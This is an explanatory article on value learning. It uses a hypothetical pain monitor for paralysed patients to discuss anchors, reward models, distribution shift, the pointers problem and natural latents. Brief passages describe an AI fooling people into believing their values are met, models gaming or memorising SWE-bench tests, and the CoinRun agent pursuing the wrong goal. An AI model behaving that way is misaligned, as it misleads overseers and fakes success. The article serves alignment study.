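# Tying learned value concepts to observable functional properties, and how the tie fails under distribution shift

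## What it means to tie a value concept to something observable

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get a system to act on what people care about by having it learn from human behaviour and judgements instead of rules written by a programmer. People describe much of what they care about with words such as "harm", "pain", "honest" or "fair", but no camera or text log records any of these directly. A learning system gets pixels, words, instrument readings and the verdicts of people who looked at the same material, and it has to work out from these what each word applies to, including in situations it was never shown.

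One approach is to tie the concept to what the thing in question does: what brings it about, what it brings about in turn, and what happens when someone intervenes on it. The alternative is to go by how the thing looks, which works for as long as looks and substance keep company. "Anchoring" is a handy description of this tying, but it is not an established term. (Psychologists use the word for a bias in estimating numbers. Statisticians have a method named anchor regression, which Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe as a balance between predicting from every recorded variable and predicting from causes alone. Neither is the subject here.)

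Researchers work on the problem under several other names. A person's values are about quantities in their own picture of the world, and the pointers problem is the question of which real things those quantities correspond to. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model, given new inputs, competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Studies of reward-model robustness test whether a learned score still follows human judgement on unfamiliar inputs. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend a concept safely from the setting where people defined it to a wider one, where its usual features may no longer occur together. Stuart Armstrong calls this breakdown "model splintering".

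In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment. They found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

### A patient in pain

A hypothetical hospital wants a system that recognises when a patient is in pain, so that it can call a nurse or adjust a drip. The system has video of the patient's face, a pulse reading, a transcript of anything the patient says, and a record of what happened after each dose of painkiller. It learns on a general ward, from patients who can move and talk. Later the hospital installs it in intensive care, where some patients have been given muscle relaxants, which paralyse the muscles but do not relieve pain. These patients cannot speak or move their faces.

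The *target concept* is what people care about and want the system to track, here the patient's pain. In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition of pain to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles one that does (Andersen, 2021, *This is not the end*). Since pain is an experience, no instrument can measure it directly. *Automated Assessment of Pain*, an overview of computer-based attempts, calls this an epistemological problem because clinicians have to infer pain, and almost all assessment relies on some feature they can quantify. Pain is therefore a *latent variable*, a quantity in someone's model of the world that they infer and never directly observe.

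The *anchor* is the observable property, or set of properties, that designers intend the system to use to recognise the target concept. In the hospital example, the anchor is all four signs, even if the trained system relies only on the face.

A *functional property* is what a thing does or is for: its causes, its effects and its response to intervention. In the philosophy of mind, functionalism holds that what makes a state a pain is the role it plays, not what it is made of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A designer can use that list to help recognise pain without accepting functionalism's account of what pain is.

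A *surface feature* is an observable trait that accompanies the concept in the training data but isn't part of what makes the concept matter. A surface feature can still belong to the concept's functional profile. A grimace, for example, belongs to the profile of pain because it is an effect of pain, but it isn't why people mind pain, and a muscle relaxant can remove the grimace without relieving the pain. A system that relies on the grimace alone treats it as the whole profile. The response to painkillers looks like a better anchor because the drug acts on the pain itself, though the system can observe that response only through the face, voice and pulse.

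The Behavioral Pain Scale, which hospital staff use for sedated patients on ventilators, has this weakness. It adds up scores of 1 to 4 for facial expression, arm movement and compliance with the ventilator, for a total between 3 (no pain) and 12. A fully paralysed patient would score at or near 3 whatever they felt. *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* excluded patients on continuous muscle relaxants because paralysis makes the scale unreliable. Heart rate and blood pressure are poor substitutes for the scale. They do not seem to be valid signs of pain in the critically ill, according to *Does the combination use of two pain assessment tools have a synergistic*, because the underlying illness and the drugs that support blood pressure also affect them.

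### From pairwise judgements to a score

A common way to bring human judgement into a system is to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outcomes or answers and is then used to train or steer the system. The people who supply the judgements usually compare options rather than score them. In the hospital, a nurse might watch recordings of two patients after treatment and pick the one who seems more comfortable.

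The standard tool for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out as follows. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

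or $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives recording A a score of 2.0 and recording B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that a nurse will pick A about 82 times in 100. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the recorded choices. The loss on this pair is about 0.20 if the nurse picked A and about 1.70 if she picked B. If she picked B, the next training step lowers A's score relative to B's. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability and losses, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

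A score of 2.0 therefore has no unit, of comfort or anything else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It describes the result as a proxy, to be judged by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. The Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values really are single numbers.

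The formula also contains no term for pain. The loss is low for any function of the recordings that ranks pairs as the nurses did. On a ward where slack faces and comfort nearly always go together, a function that measures facial tension will do this about as well as one that tracks pain. Facial tension is then a *confound*, a surface feature so correlated with the target concept in training that the two can't be distinguished from the data. More comparisons from the same ward will not help much. The nurses also saw the faces, so their rankings may themselves partly reflect facial tension. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data for language models are judgements and not ground truth, since a labeller may prefer the longer answer because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

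Such a model could give a recording of a paralysed patient in severe pain the same score as one of someone peacefully asleep. If the system also chose the drugs, a muscle relaxant would raise the score about as much as morphine.

### New inputs, or a new relation

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system trains on and those it receives in use. Inputs unlike the training data are called *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Here $X$ stands for the signs and $Y$ for whether the patient is in pain. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) divides shifts into changes in $P(X)$, the mix of inputs, and changes in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between inputs and label.

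Suppose the hospital extends the system to a geriatric ward, where the faces are older and the resting pulses different, but a given set of signs still indicates pain as strongly as before. Only the inputs have shifted. The relation between inputs and labels can also change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from radiology in which, after 2020, the same patchy patterns on a chest X-ray that used to be labeled "bacterial pneumonia" might instead be COVID-19 pneumonia. Where the condition causes the signs, as pain does, the survey defines the change as a shift in $P(X \mid Y)$, or how people with the condition look. A relaxant causes such a shift because patients who would have grimaced now lie still.

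But whether the system faces new inputs or a new relation can depend on the hospital's record-keeping. Let $R$ be 1 if the patient has had a relaxant and 0 if not. What the visible signs indicate is an average over the two possibilities:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{r} P(Y \mid X, R=r)\,P(R=r \mid X).$$

If the system doesn't receive $R$ as an input, it can learn only the left-hand side. On the general ward $R$ is always 0. In intensive care it is often 1, so the weights in the average change, and so does what a still face indicates about $Y$, even though bodies and drugs work the same way in both places. If the inputs include the drug chart, the system can try to learn $P(Y \mid X, R)$, which is the same in both places. Paralysed patients are then new inputs, because the general ward never produced their combinations of signs and drug.

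Reddy and colleagues make the general point that shifts usually come from a change in the distribution of some unobserved variable. For any given value of that variable, the joint distribution of inputs and outcome stays the same, but a system without access to the variable cannot detect this stability. This would also explain why, as *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* reports, the relation between inputs and outcome often changes in tabular data, where variables are often missing, while in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, the shifts are mostly in the inputs.

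Recording the relaxant is not enough if every patient in training had $R=0$. The data then contain no information about $P(Y \mid X, R=1)$, so the system's output for patients with $R=1$ depends on how it extrapolates. Even the two-way division becomes unreliable in this situation. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined when training inputs and new inputs do not cover the same range.

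Clinicians get around the difficulty by basing treatment on whether a patient has been given a paralyzing drug, rather than on the patient's facial expression. Guidelines recommend both sedation and painkillers during neuromuscular blockade (the paralysis these drugs produce). *Guideline-Concordant Sedative and Analgesia Use in Critically Ill Patients* found that patients in 871 US hospitals received both on 95.1% of 363,382 patient-days.

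### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the system reports "no pain" for a paralysed patient who has just had surgery. Someone at the bedside has reason to distrust this report. It could have come about in three ways, which look the same from the bedside but need different fixes.

The system learned the wrong concept, facial tension, and applies it correctly, since the face is slack. When a system acts on such a mistake, the result is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which presents the first empirical demonstrations, defines it as an agent keeping its capabilities out of distribution while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which rules out plain incompetence.

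**The system learned the right concept and misapplies it.** It distinguishes pain from facial tension and gives no weight to a paralysed face, but it treats a pulse that other drugs are holding steady as a sign of calm. This is a failure of capability, and better modelling of drugs and pulses should reduce it. If the system has the wrong concept, however, better modelling can make its behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a biased reward model. Improving the model of the world could make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

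One experiment comes close to the hospital example, though it concerns awareness, not pain, and used healthy volunteers who let anaesthetists paralyse them while awake. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) analysed brain recordings from six people in three states: awake and unparalysed, awake and paralysed, and sedated and paralysed. They trained classifiers to tell the first state from the last, a common way to test EEG measures of awareness, and several did so almost perfectly. They then ran the classifiers on recordings from the awake, paralysed state. The classifier using Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure of how irregular the signal is, labelled 0% of the five-second segments as aware, while the one using power in the alpha band (8–13 Hz) labelled 93% as aware.

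In the training data every sedated person was also paralysed, so muscle activity was perfectly confounded with awareness, and the researchers suspect that many of the measures track muscle activity. This suggests that those measures capture the wrong concept. However, some of the error remained when recordings of the awake-paralysed state were added to the training data, which suggests that the features themselves overlap between the two paralysed states. For those measures the problem is the anchor, and retraining on it will not separate the two states. The 93% figure is imprecise because there were only six participants (the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%), and the researchers could not verify that the sedated volunteers were unaware. The complexity measure's failure is harder to attribute to the small sample, since the drop under paralysis was large and appeared in every participant.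 Commercial monitors have had similar problems. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* cites studies in which one widely used index fell as low as 44 in awake, paralysed volunteers, which is within the target range for surgery.

**The concept has no settled application to the case.** The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the language of rules has an "open texture", with clear cases in the middle and indeterminate ones at the fringe. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies this idea to AI alignment, explaining that a judge has to use discretion in fringe cases, based on context and underlying goals, and that the decision then guides later cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly argues that a principle developers write for an AI system can be perfectly clear and still leave open how it applies to a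 particular case, so people who hold to it can reasonably disagree.

The awake, paralysed patient is a different kind of case, because it involves a factual mistake that testimony could correct. Physiologists long assumed that curare, a paralytic, was also an anaesthetic. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* recounts how Claude Bernard challenged this assumption in the nineteenth century, partly by citing survivors of curare poisoning who had been conscious throughout.

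People with a prolonged disorder of consciousness, who may show little or no sign of awareness for months or years, are a better candidate. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* quotes a note to the 2020 definition of pain, under which being unable to communicate does not rule out pain. Much of the uncertainty is again about what is going on in the person, but some may be about what the word "pain" means. If an injury still produces a bodily reaction, but the person no longer believes that something is wrong or wishes to be out of that state, it is not obvious whether "pain" applies. Further comparisons from the general ward cannot settle this, because the nurses there never had to decide it.

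## Choosing the observable properties

Before designers can choose an anchor for pain, they need to know what it should point to. "The patient's pain" is a quantity in the staff's model of the world, and the system builds its own model, which may divide the world into different concepts. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, called this the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment. He thought it was harder to say what people's values refer to than to say what the values are.

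### The pointers problem

Wentworth models a person as an ideal Bayesian agent, someone who holds a causal model of the world, updates it correctly on evidence and picks the action with the highest expected utility. In simplified notation, the person chooses an action $a$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\,u(Z)\mid do(a)\,],$$

where $M$ is the person's model, $Z$ stands for the variables they care about, $u$ gives the value they put on each state of those variables, and $do(a)$ means taking the action. Nearly everything in $Z$ is latent. People care about other people, trees and cars, all of which they infer from light and sound, and they care very little about the light and sound.

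They also care about $Z$ itself, not their estimate of it. A nurse wants the patient's pain to be gone, not just to believe that it is. But the expectation in the formula is an estimate made inside $M$, and $Z$ may have no meaning outside $M$.

This can go wrong in several ways. The variable may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. In Wentworth's example, a person values the happiness of ghosts. An AI could persuade the person that the ghosts are happy, but it could not make them happy, because ghosts don't exist. The person may also never have estimated the variable. Wentworth compares the mind to a program that computes a quantity only when it is needed, which is how someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. Even a perfect reasoner may be unable to determine the variable from the data. For example, a video of a paralysed patient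 does not show whether she is in pain.

Each of the obvious ways around this fails in some cases. Suppose the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide under way in an obscure country, but few of its pictures show it. People rank that world about as high as one without the genocide, and give low ranks only to worlds where they happen to see mass graves. The AI may conclude that they prefer genocides that go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead helps only if they can foresee the consequences and their model of the world can represent the actions, as a premodern model could not have represented genetic engineering. Watching what people do also falls short, because their behaviour depends only on their estimates of the world and doesn't show how much they value a stranger whom none of their choices affect.

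If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the model's errors and predicts badly, but if it uses a better model, $u$ may no longer have any inputs. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the variables in $Z$ correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means here. Real people are not ideal Bayesians, but that doesn't weaken the argument much, since the difficulty arises even for someone who reasons perfectly.

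### Tracking the truth by people's own lights

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several difficulties that are often conflated. One is that people lack the processing power to apply their values to every option, so it is unclear what a full evaluation would be. Another is identifiability. Stuart Armstrong has argued that too many combinations of values and irrationality fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because a simple explanation can get the values exactly backwards. Demski thinks Wentworth is mainly concerned with a mismatch between two models' *ontologies*, the sets of things each model represents as real.

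His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden state that produces the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no hidden state behind them. Suppose people want to be rid of depression, and an AI understands all the links between the symptoms but has no variable for depression itself. The AI should not try to convince people that they are cured, and it would do a poor job if it used their cruder model. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that the system should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one.

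He proposes instead that the AI tracks pain by the staff's own standards if, in their model, $\hat Z_{\text{AI}}$, the AI's estimate of a patient's pain, correlates robustly with $Z$. Correlation with the staff's estimate, $\hat Z_{\text{H}}$, is the wrong target because the AI could achieve it by fooling them. On this view, the staff can consistently believe that the AI judges pain better than they do, much as someone might trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own.

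The hospital's reward model is trained on the nurses' choices, which record $\hat Z_{\text{H}}$, so minimising its loss moves it towards the nurses' estimates, including their errors. Under Demski's criterion, the designers would ask whether staff who know how the system works, and what muscle relaxants do, would expect its output to track the patient's pain. The staff's answer can be wrong if their beliefs are wrong. For example, the physiologists who thought curare was an anaesthetic would have approved of a monitor that classified limp patients as unconscious.

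### Natural abstractions as a reply

If most minds that study the same world end up with the same concepts, an AI will have a variable for pain, or something close to it, and its designers only need to find it. This hope rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that a small summary of a system captures everything about it that matters far away, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds learn roughly the same ones. A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but one needs only the gear's angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth treated the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim and wrote that the tools to test it did not yet exist.

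*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two agents are guaranteed to share a concept. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Both latents satisfy *mediation*, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Alice's latent also satisfies *redundancy* if she can work it out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone.

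If each observable by itself determines Alice's latent, then her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses to make $X_1$ and $X_2$ conditionally independent. Anything she can recover from each observable separately is information the two share, and all shared information has to pass through Bob's latent. The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the two independent. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if each observable by itself determines hers.

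Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately sized chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and the details of distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and any theory that fully explains how the chunks relate must contain it in some form.

The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately, with the errors measured in bits of entropy. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. From the second batch, she can almost always tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left over. It follows that the coin's bias determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12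 bits.

Much more has to be true before this helps with pain or honesty. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) break the hypothesis into its parts. Most minds would have to draw on the same small stock of information. The concepts in that stock would have to be roughly discrete, with gaps between them, so that pointing close to the right one is good enough. A general-purpose mind would have to be able to learn any of these concepts, and both people and machine-learning models would have to use them in practice. No theorem at the time implied this kind of convergence. The evidence from neural networks was mixed. Networks often develop similar features, but one set of experiments found different representations in networks with the same architecture and training data order.

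Some of their objections also apply to the 2025 theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observables. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always both at positive positions or both at negative ones. If the observables are the two positions, they share information, because each reveals the sign of the other. If the observables are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which physicists use just as readily, the redundancy disappears. The theory also doesn't account for how hard it is to extract information. Bob's latent might determine Alice's only in the way that the output of a cryptographic one-way function determines its input, in which case computing Alice's latent from Bob's would be infeasible.

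The worked examples are also far from ethics. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) notes that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases and dogs, and very rarely discuss anything like friendship or loyalty. Its starter list of test cases includes monogamy and consciousness, but it does not yet work through the mathematics for them.

The hypothesis could still be useful if it is only partly true. Jenner and colleagues point out that even if "human values" as a whole are not a natural abstraction, AI systems might have simple internal representations of many human concepts, which researchers could then find. But having a concept of pain would not make a system act to relieve pain. Its designers would still need to connect the concept to the system's goals, which requires describing the concept or providing examples that pick it out.

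### Defining a concept by its role

A reader commenting on *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats vary a great deal physically, and the concept seems to depend on their shared function, which is to seat one person.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a general recipe for definitions of this kind. To define pain, collect the commonplaces that everyone accepts about it and write them as one long statement $T(\text{pain}, o_1, \dots, o_n)$, where $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are terms that people already understand, such as "injury" and "wince". Then put a variable in place of the word "pain":

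$$\text{pain} = \text{the } x \text{ such that } T(x, o_1, \dots, o_n).$$

Pain is whatever state fills that role. A designer can write this definition without knowing which state that is, just as a detective can describe a suspect as "whoever had the key and left before ten" without knowing the suspect's name.

Such a definition lists only typical causes and effects. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis imagined a man whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach, and makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics. Lewis held that this man is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally, even though it does not play that role in him. In the more realistic case of the paralysed patient, pain has its usual causes but lacks most of its visible effects. A system that checks for those effects will miss her pain. A system could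 avoid this error by recognising the underlying state, but building one would require knowing what that state is in the brain and how to measure it.

The role of a moral concept can be hard to write down. Commenters on *A Test Suite for Concepts* tried with honesty. One pointed out that an ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but would not really call the person who set it dishonest. Another hesitated to call a wartime ambush dishonest, but had no doubt about waving a white flag to lure soldiers into a trap, because both sides want surrender to remain a usable signal. "Causes false beliefs" is therefore too broad. The role has to mention communication and what the parties rely on it for. A third commenter thought that "dishonest" also expresses disapproval, so people don't use the word for deception they think is justified. If that is right, we can't settle every case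 from a list of causes and effects without first deciding whether the deception was justified.

More than one thing can fit even a good description of a role. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its rivers is a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before chemists could tell the two apart, people on both planets called their liquid "water" and used it in the same ways. Putnam argued that the word still referred to different substances, because its reference depends on what is in the speaker's surroundings. Both liquids would satisfy an anchor based on water's everyday behaviour. A longer list of properties, including how the liquid reacts in a laboratory, would separate them, so part of the difficulty comes from how much of the role the designers leave out.

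Whether this matters for a value depends on whether people care about the role or about what fills it. A thirsty person has little reason to prefer H₂O if XYZ quenches thirst and does no harm, and someone furnishing a waiting room will accept anything that people can comfortably sit on. With pain, people care about what fills the role. A training mannequin can groan, show a racing pulse and settle down when a student gives the right drug, which fills a crude version of the role, but nobody has a reason to comfort it. Wentworth makes a similar point about smiles, which may be rictus grins, while people care about what is going on inside. One test is whether people would feel cheated on discovering a substitution. Diners wouldn't mind learning that their chairs were really stools, but relatives would feel cheated if they learned that a "comfortable" patient was only paralysed.

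### The hospital example in numbers

The anchor chosen on functional grounds can differ from the one that gives the highest training accuracy. Suppose 30% of the patients on the general ward are in pain. A grimace appears in 90% of those in pain and in 10% of the rest. Staff could instead give a painkiller and watch for a drop in pulse, which appears in 80% of the patients who were in pain and in 20% of the rest. A system that reports pain whenever it sees a grimace is right 90% of the time, and one that uses the pulse test is right 80%.

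Now suppose every patient gets a relaxant. For simplicity, assume that 30% are still in pain and that the relaxant doesn't affect the pulse test. Nobody grimaces, so the system that relies on the face never reports pain.

| Per 1,000 patients | Correct | Pain missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ward, face | 900 | 30 | 70 |
| General ward, pulse test | 800 | 60 | 140 |
| Under a relaxant, face | 700 | 300 | 0 |
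| Under a relaxant, pulse test | 800 | 60 | 140 |

The face still scores 70%, which looks like a moderate decline, but it now misses every patient in pain. On the ward, the chance that a patient without a grimace is in pain is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.03}{0.66} \approx 4.5\%.$$

Under the relaxant, the probability is 30%, the same as before anyone looked at the face. A system that reports probabilities would still report 4.5%, so it would be confident and wrong.

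A designer who chooses the anchor by its accuracy on the ward will choose facial expression. Even if the designer adds paralysed patients to the test set, facial expression still has the higher overall accuracy until those patients make up half of the set. If the designer counts missed cases of pain instead, the pulse test does better once paralysed patients make up more than one in nine of the set.

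Using both signs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the two signs are independent given whether the patient is in pain. The most accurate rule on the ward then reports pain only when both are present, and it is right 90.2% of the time. Only 16% of ward patients with a pulse drop but no grimace are in pain. In intensive care the same rule never reports pain, because nobody grimaces. A paralysed patient whose pulse drops after a painkiller has a 63% chance of having been in pain, but the system can reach that figure only if it is told to disregard the face.

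From these figures, pain also seems far from being a natural latent over these two signs. Before any observation, the uncertainty about a ward patient's pain is 0.88 bits. Seeing the face reduces it to 0.43 bits on average, and the pulse test reduces it to 0.65. Redundancy would require both remaining uncertainties to be near zero. With errors this large, the bound in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is above 0.88 bits, so it doesn't guarantee that another mind explaining the same two signs would have a variable for pain.

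The assumption about the pulse is generous, because heart rate is an unreliable sign of pain in the critically ill. In a real unit, the test would probably score well below 80%. A functional property is a better anchor only where the conditions it depends on still hold.

### Correct code and passing tests

The software engineering benchmark SWE-bench used a functional anchor from the start. It gives a language model a software project and a description of a real bug or missing feature, then runs tests on the code the model writes. The target concept is code that fixes the bug or adds the feature as described, and the anchor is passing the tests. This is much better than judging code by how it looks, because the tests check what the code does. But they check only some of what correct code does, so faulty code can pass if no test reaches the fault. Correct code can also fail if a test requires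 something that isn't in the description, such as a particular function name.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The audit covered 138 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions. Human reviewers had screened all 500 tasks for problems of this kind before the benchmark's release in 2024.

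The 59.4% figure applies only to the sample. Tests that reject correct code cause failures, so a sample of tasks that models often fail will contain an unusually high share of such tests. The share for the full benchmark is at least 16.4%, the figure if none of the other 362 tasks has the fault. The sample is also poorly suited to finding tests that let faulty code through, since those would mostly belong to tasks that models appear to solve.

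The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in frontier models' training data. A pass on one of these may come from memory, so it no longer indicates the same ability, even if the tests haven't changed. And if developers train a model on tests like these, the training can reward it for meeting the tests' unstated demands, or for gaming them outright, instead of for writing code that works.

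### What to look for, and what it costs

The face looks like the best anchor in the ward data, so any reason to choose another has to come from outside those data. One way to find such a reason is to trace how the concept produces each sign and ask what could interrupt the process. Pain affects the nerves, the nerves move the facial muscles, and the camera records the movement. A muscle relaxant interrupts this at the muscles, and so does anything else that keeps the face still. Signs recorded closer to the pain have fewer steps that can fail. They are usually harder to measure, though, and can still fail, as some of the EEG measures that Halder and colleagues tested did under paralysis.

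Responses to an intervention, such as the painkiller test, are often more informative than signs the system only observes, but someone has to intervene to get them. In the hospital example, for every 1,000 patients, staff would give the drug to 700 who were not in pain, and the system could not repeat the test every few minutes.

Choosing several properties helps if a single event is unlikely to disable all of them. A muscle relaxant disables both the face and the voice, so the face and the pulse are a better pair. But the designers also have to decide what the system should do when the face and the pulse disagree, and a rule learned from the ward data would be wrong for paralysed patients. They could write a rule that ignores the face whenever the drug chart lists a relaxant, but this approach works only for interruptions that they anticipated and the hospital recorded.

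The measure of success should reflect how much each kind of error matters. Accuracy gives equal weight to missing a patient in agony and disturbing one who is comfortable. Giving more weight to missed pain would favour the pulse test sooner, but with twice as many false alarms on the ward. How many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case is a value judgement, and the designers have to make it, or ask the people affected, before they compare anchors.

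Where people care about what fills the role, the designers also need a way to check it without relying on the anchor. For code, an experienced engineer can read a sample of passing and failing solutions, though this is slow and expensive. For pain, staff can ask patients once the relaxant has worn off. The answers come too late to help those patients, but they can show whether the monitor was right. They are also incomplete, because sedatives can impair memory and a patient who remembers nothing may still have been in pain.

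## Collecting feedback that separates the concept from its companions

Even if the designers choose the pulse test over the face, a learner may not use it, because the nurses' comparisons from the ward still fit both pain and facial tension. The designers need feedback that would differ depending on which of the two the nurses were judging.

### What one comparison is worth

Take an idealised learner that has to choose between only two hypotheses. Under $C$, nurses prefer the patient in less pain. Under $S$, they prefer the patient with the slacker face. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the data $D$:

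$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(S)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,C)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,S)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the pair of recordings in comparison $i$, and $y_i$ is the nurse's choice. If the patient in less pain has the slacker face in every pair, both hypotheses give each choice the same probability. Every fraction is then 1, so the odds do not change, even after a million comparisons.

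Some pairs would split the hypotheses, such as a paralysed patient in severe pain next to a comfortable one who is frowning at a crossword. Suppose the nurses judge by pain, but 10% of the recorded choices are wrong at random. On a splitting pair, a correct choice is nine times as probable under $C$ as under $S$, so it adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ nats of evidence for $C$ (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A wrong choice subtracts the same amount. The average gain is

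$$0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9=0.8\ln 9\approx 1.76\ \text{nats}.$$

Faces are easy to read from video, so suppose the learner starts out favouring $S$ by 1000 to 1. That prior is worth $\ln 1000\approx 6.91$ nats. At 1.76 nats per splitting pair, cancelling it takes $6.91/1.76\approx 3.9$, or about four, such pairs. Collecting four takes about 400 comparisons if 1% of the data splits the hypotheses, but no amount of data is enough if none of it does.

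These are averages, so a careful designer would collect more comparisons. Each splitting pair adds or subtracts 2.20 nats of evidence for $C$, so $C$ is favored only once correct choices outnumber wrong ones by four, which takes five splitting pairs on average. A batch of 400 comparisons has about a 43% chance of containing fewer than four splitting pairs. With 1,000 comparisons, evidence at the average rate would favor $C$ by about 40,000 to 1.

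If 30% of the labels are wrong, each splitting pair adds only 0.34 nats, and the learner needs about twenty of them. This calculation assumes random errors, but nurses who watch a recording of a paralysed patient see the same slack face as the system. If they are right about such pairs only 40% of the time while the learner assumes 90%, each pair adds 0.44 nats on average in favour of $S$, and collecting more of them makes things worse. The labels for these pairs have to come from something other than the recording, such as what the patient reports afterwards.

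A real neural network could learn any of a vast number of functions, not just one of two hypotheses, and its training is not Bayesian updating. That makes the figure of four much less dependable, but confounded data is still a problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma for agents in general: if training is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one on new inputs.

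### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding it only for getting the coin. The agent always started on the left, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The layouts varied widely, but going right led to the coin in all of them, so the reward did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

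An overall score can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's extra 3.63 points may come from avoiding monsters and holes better. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

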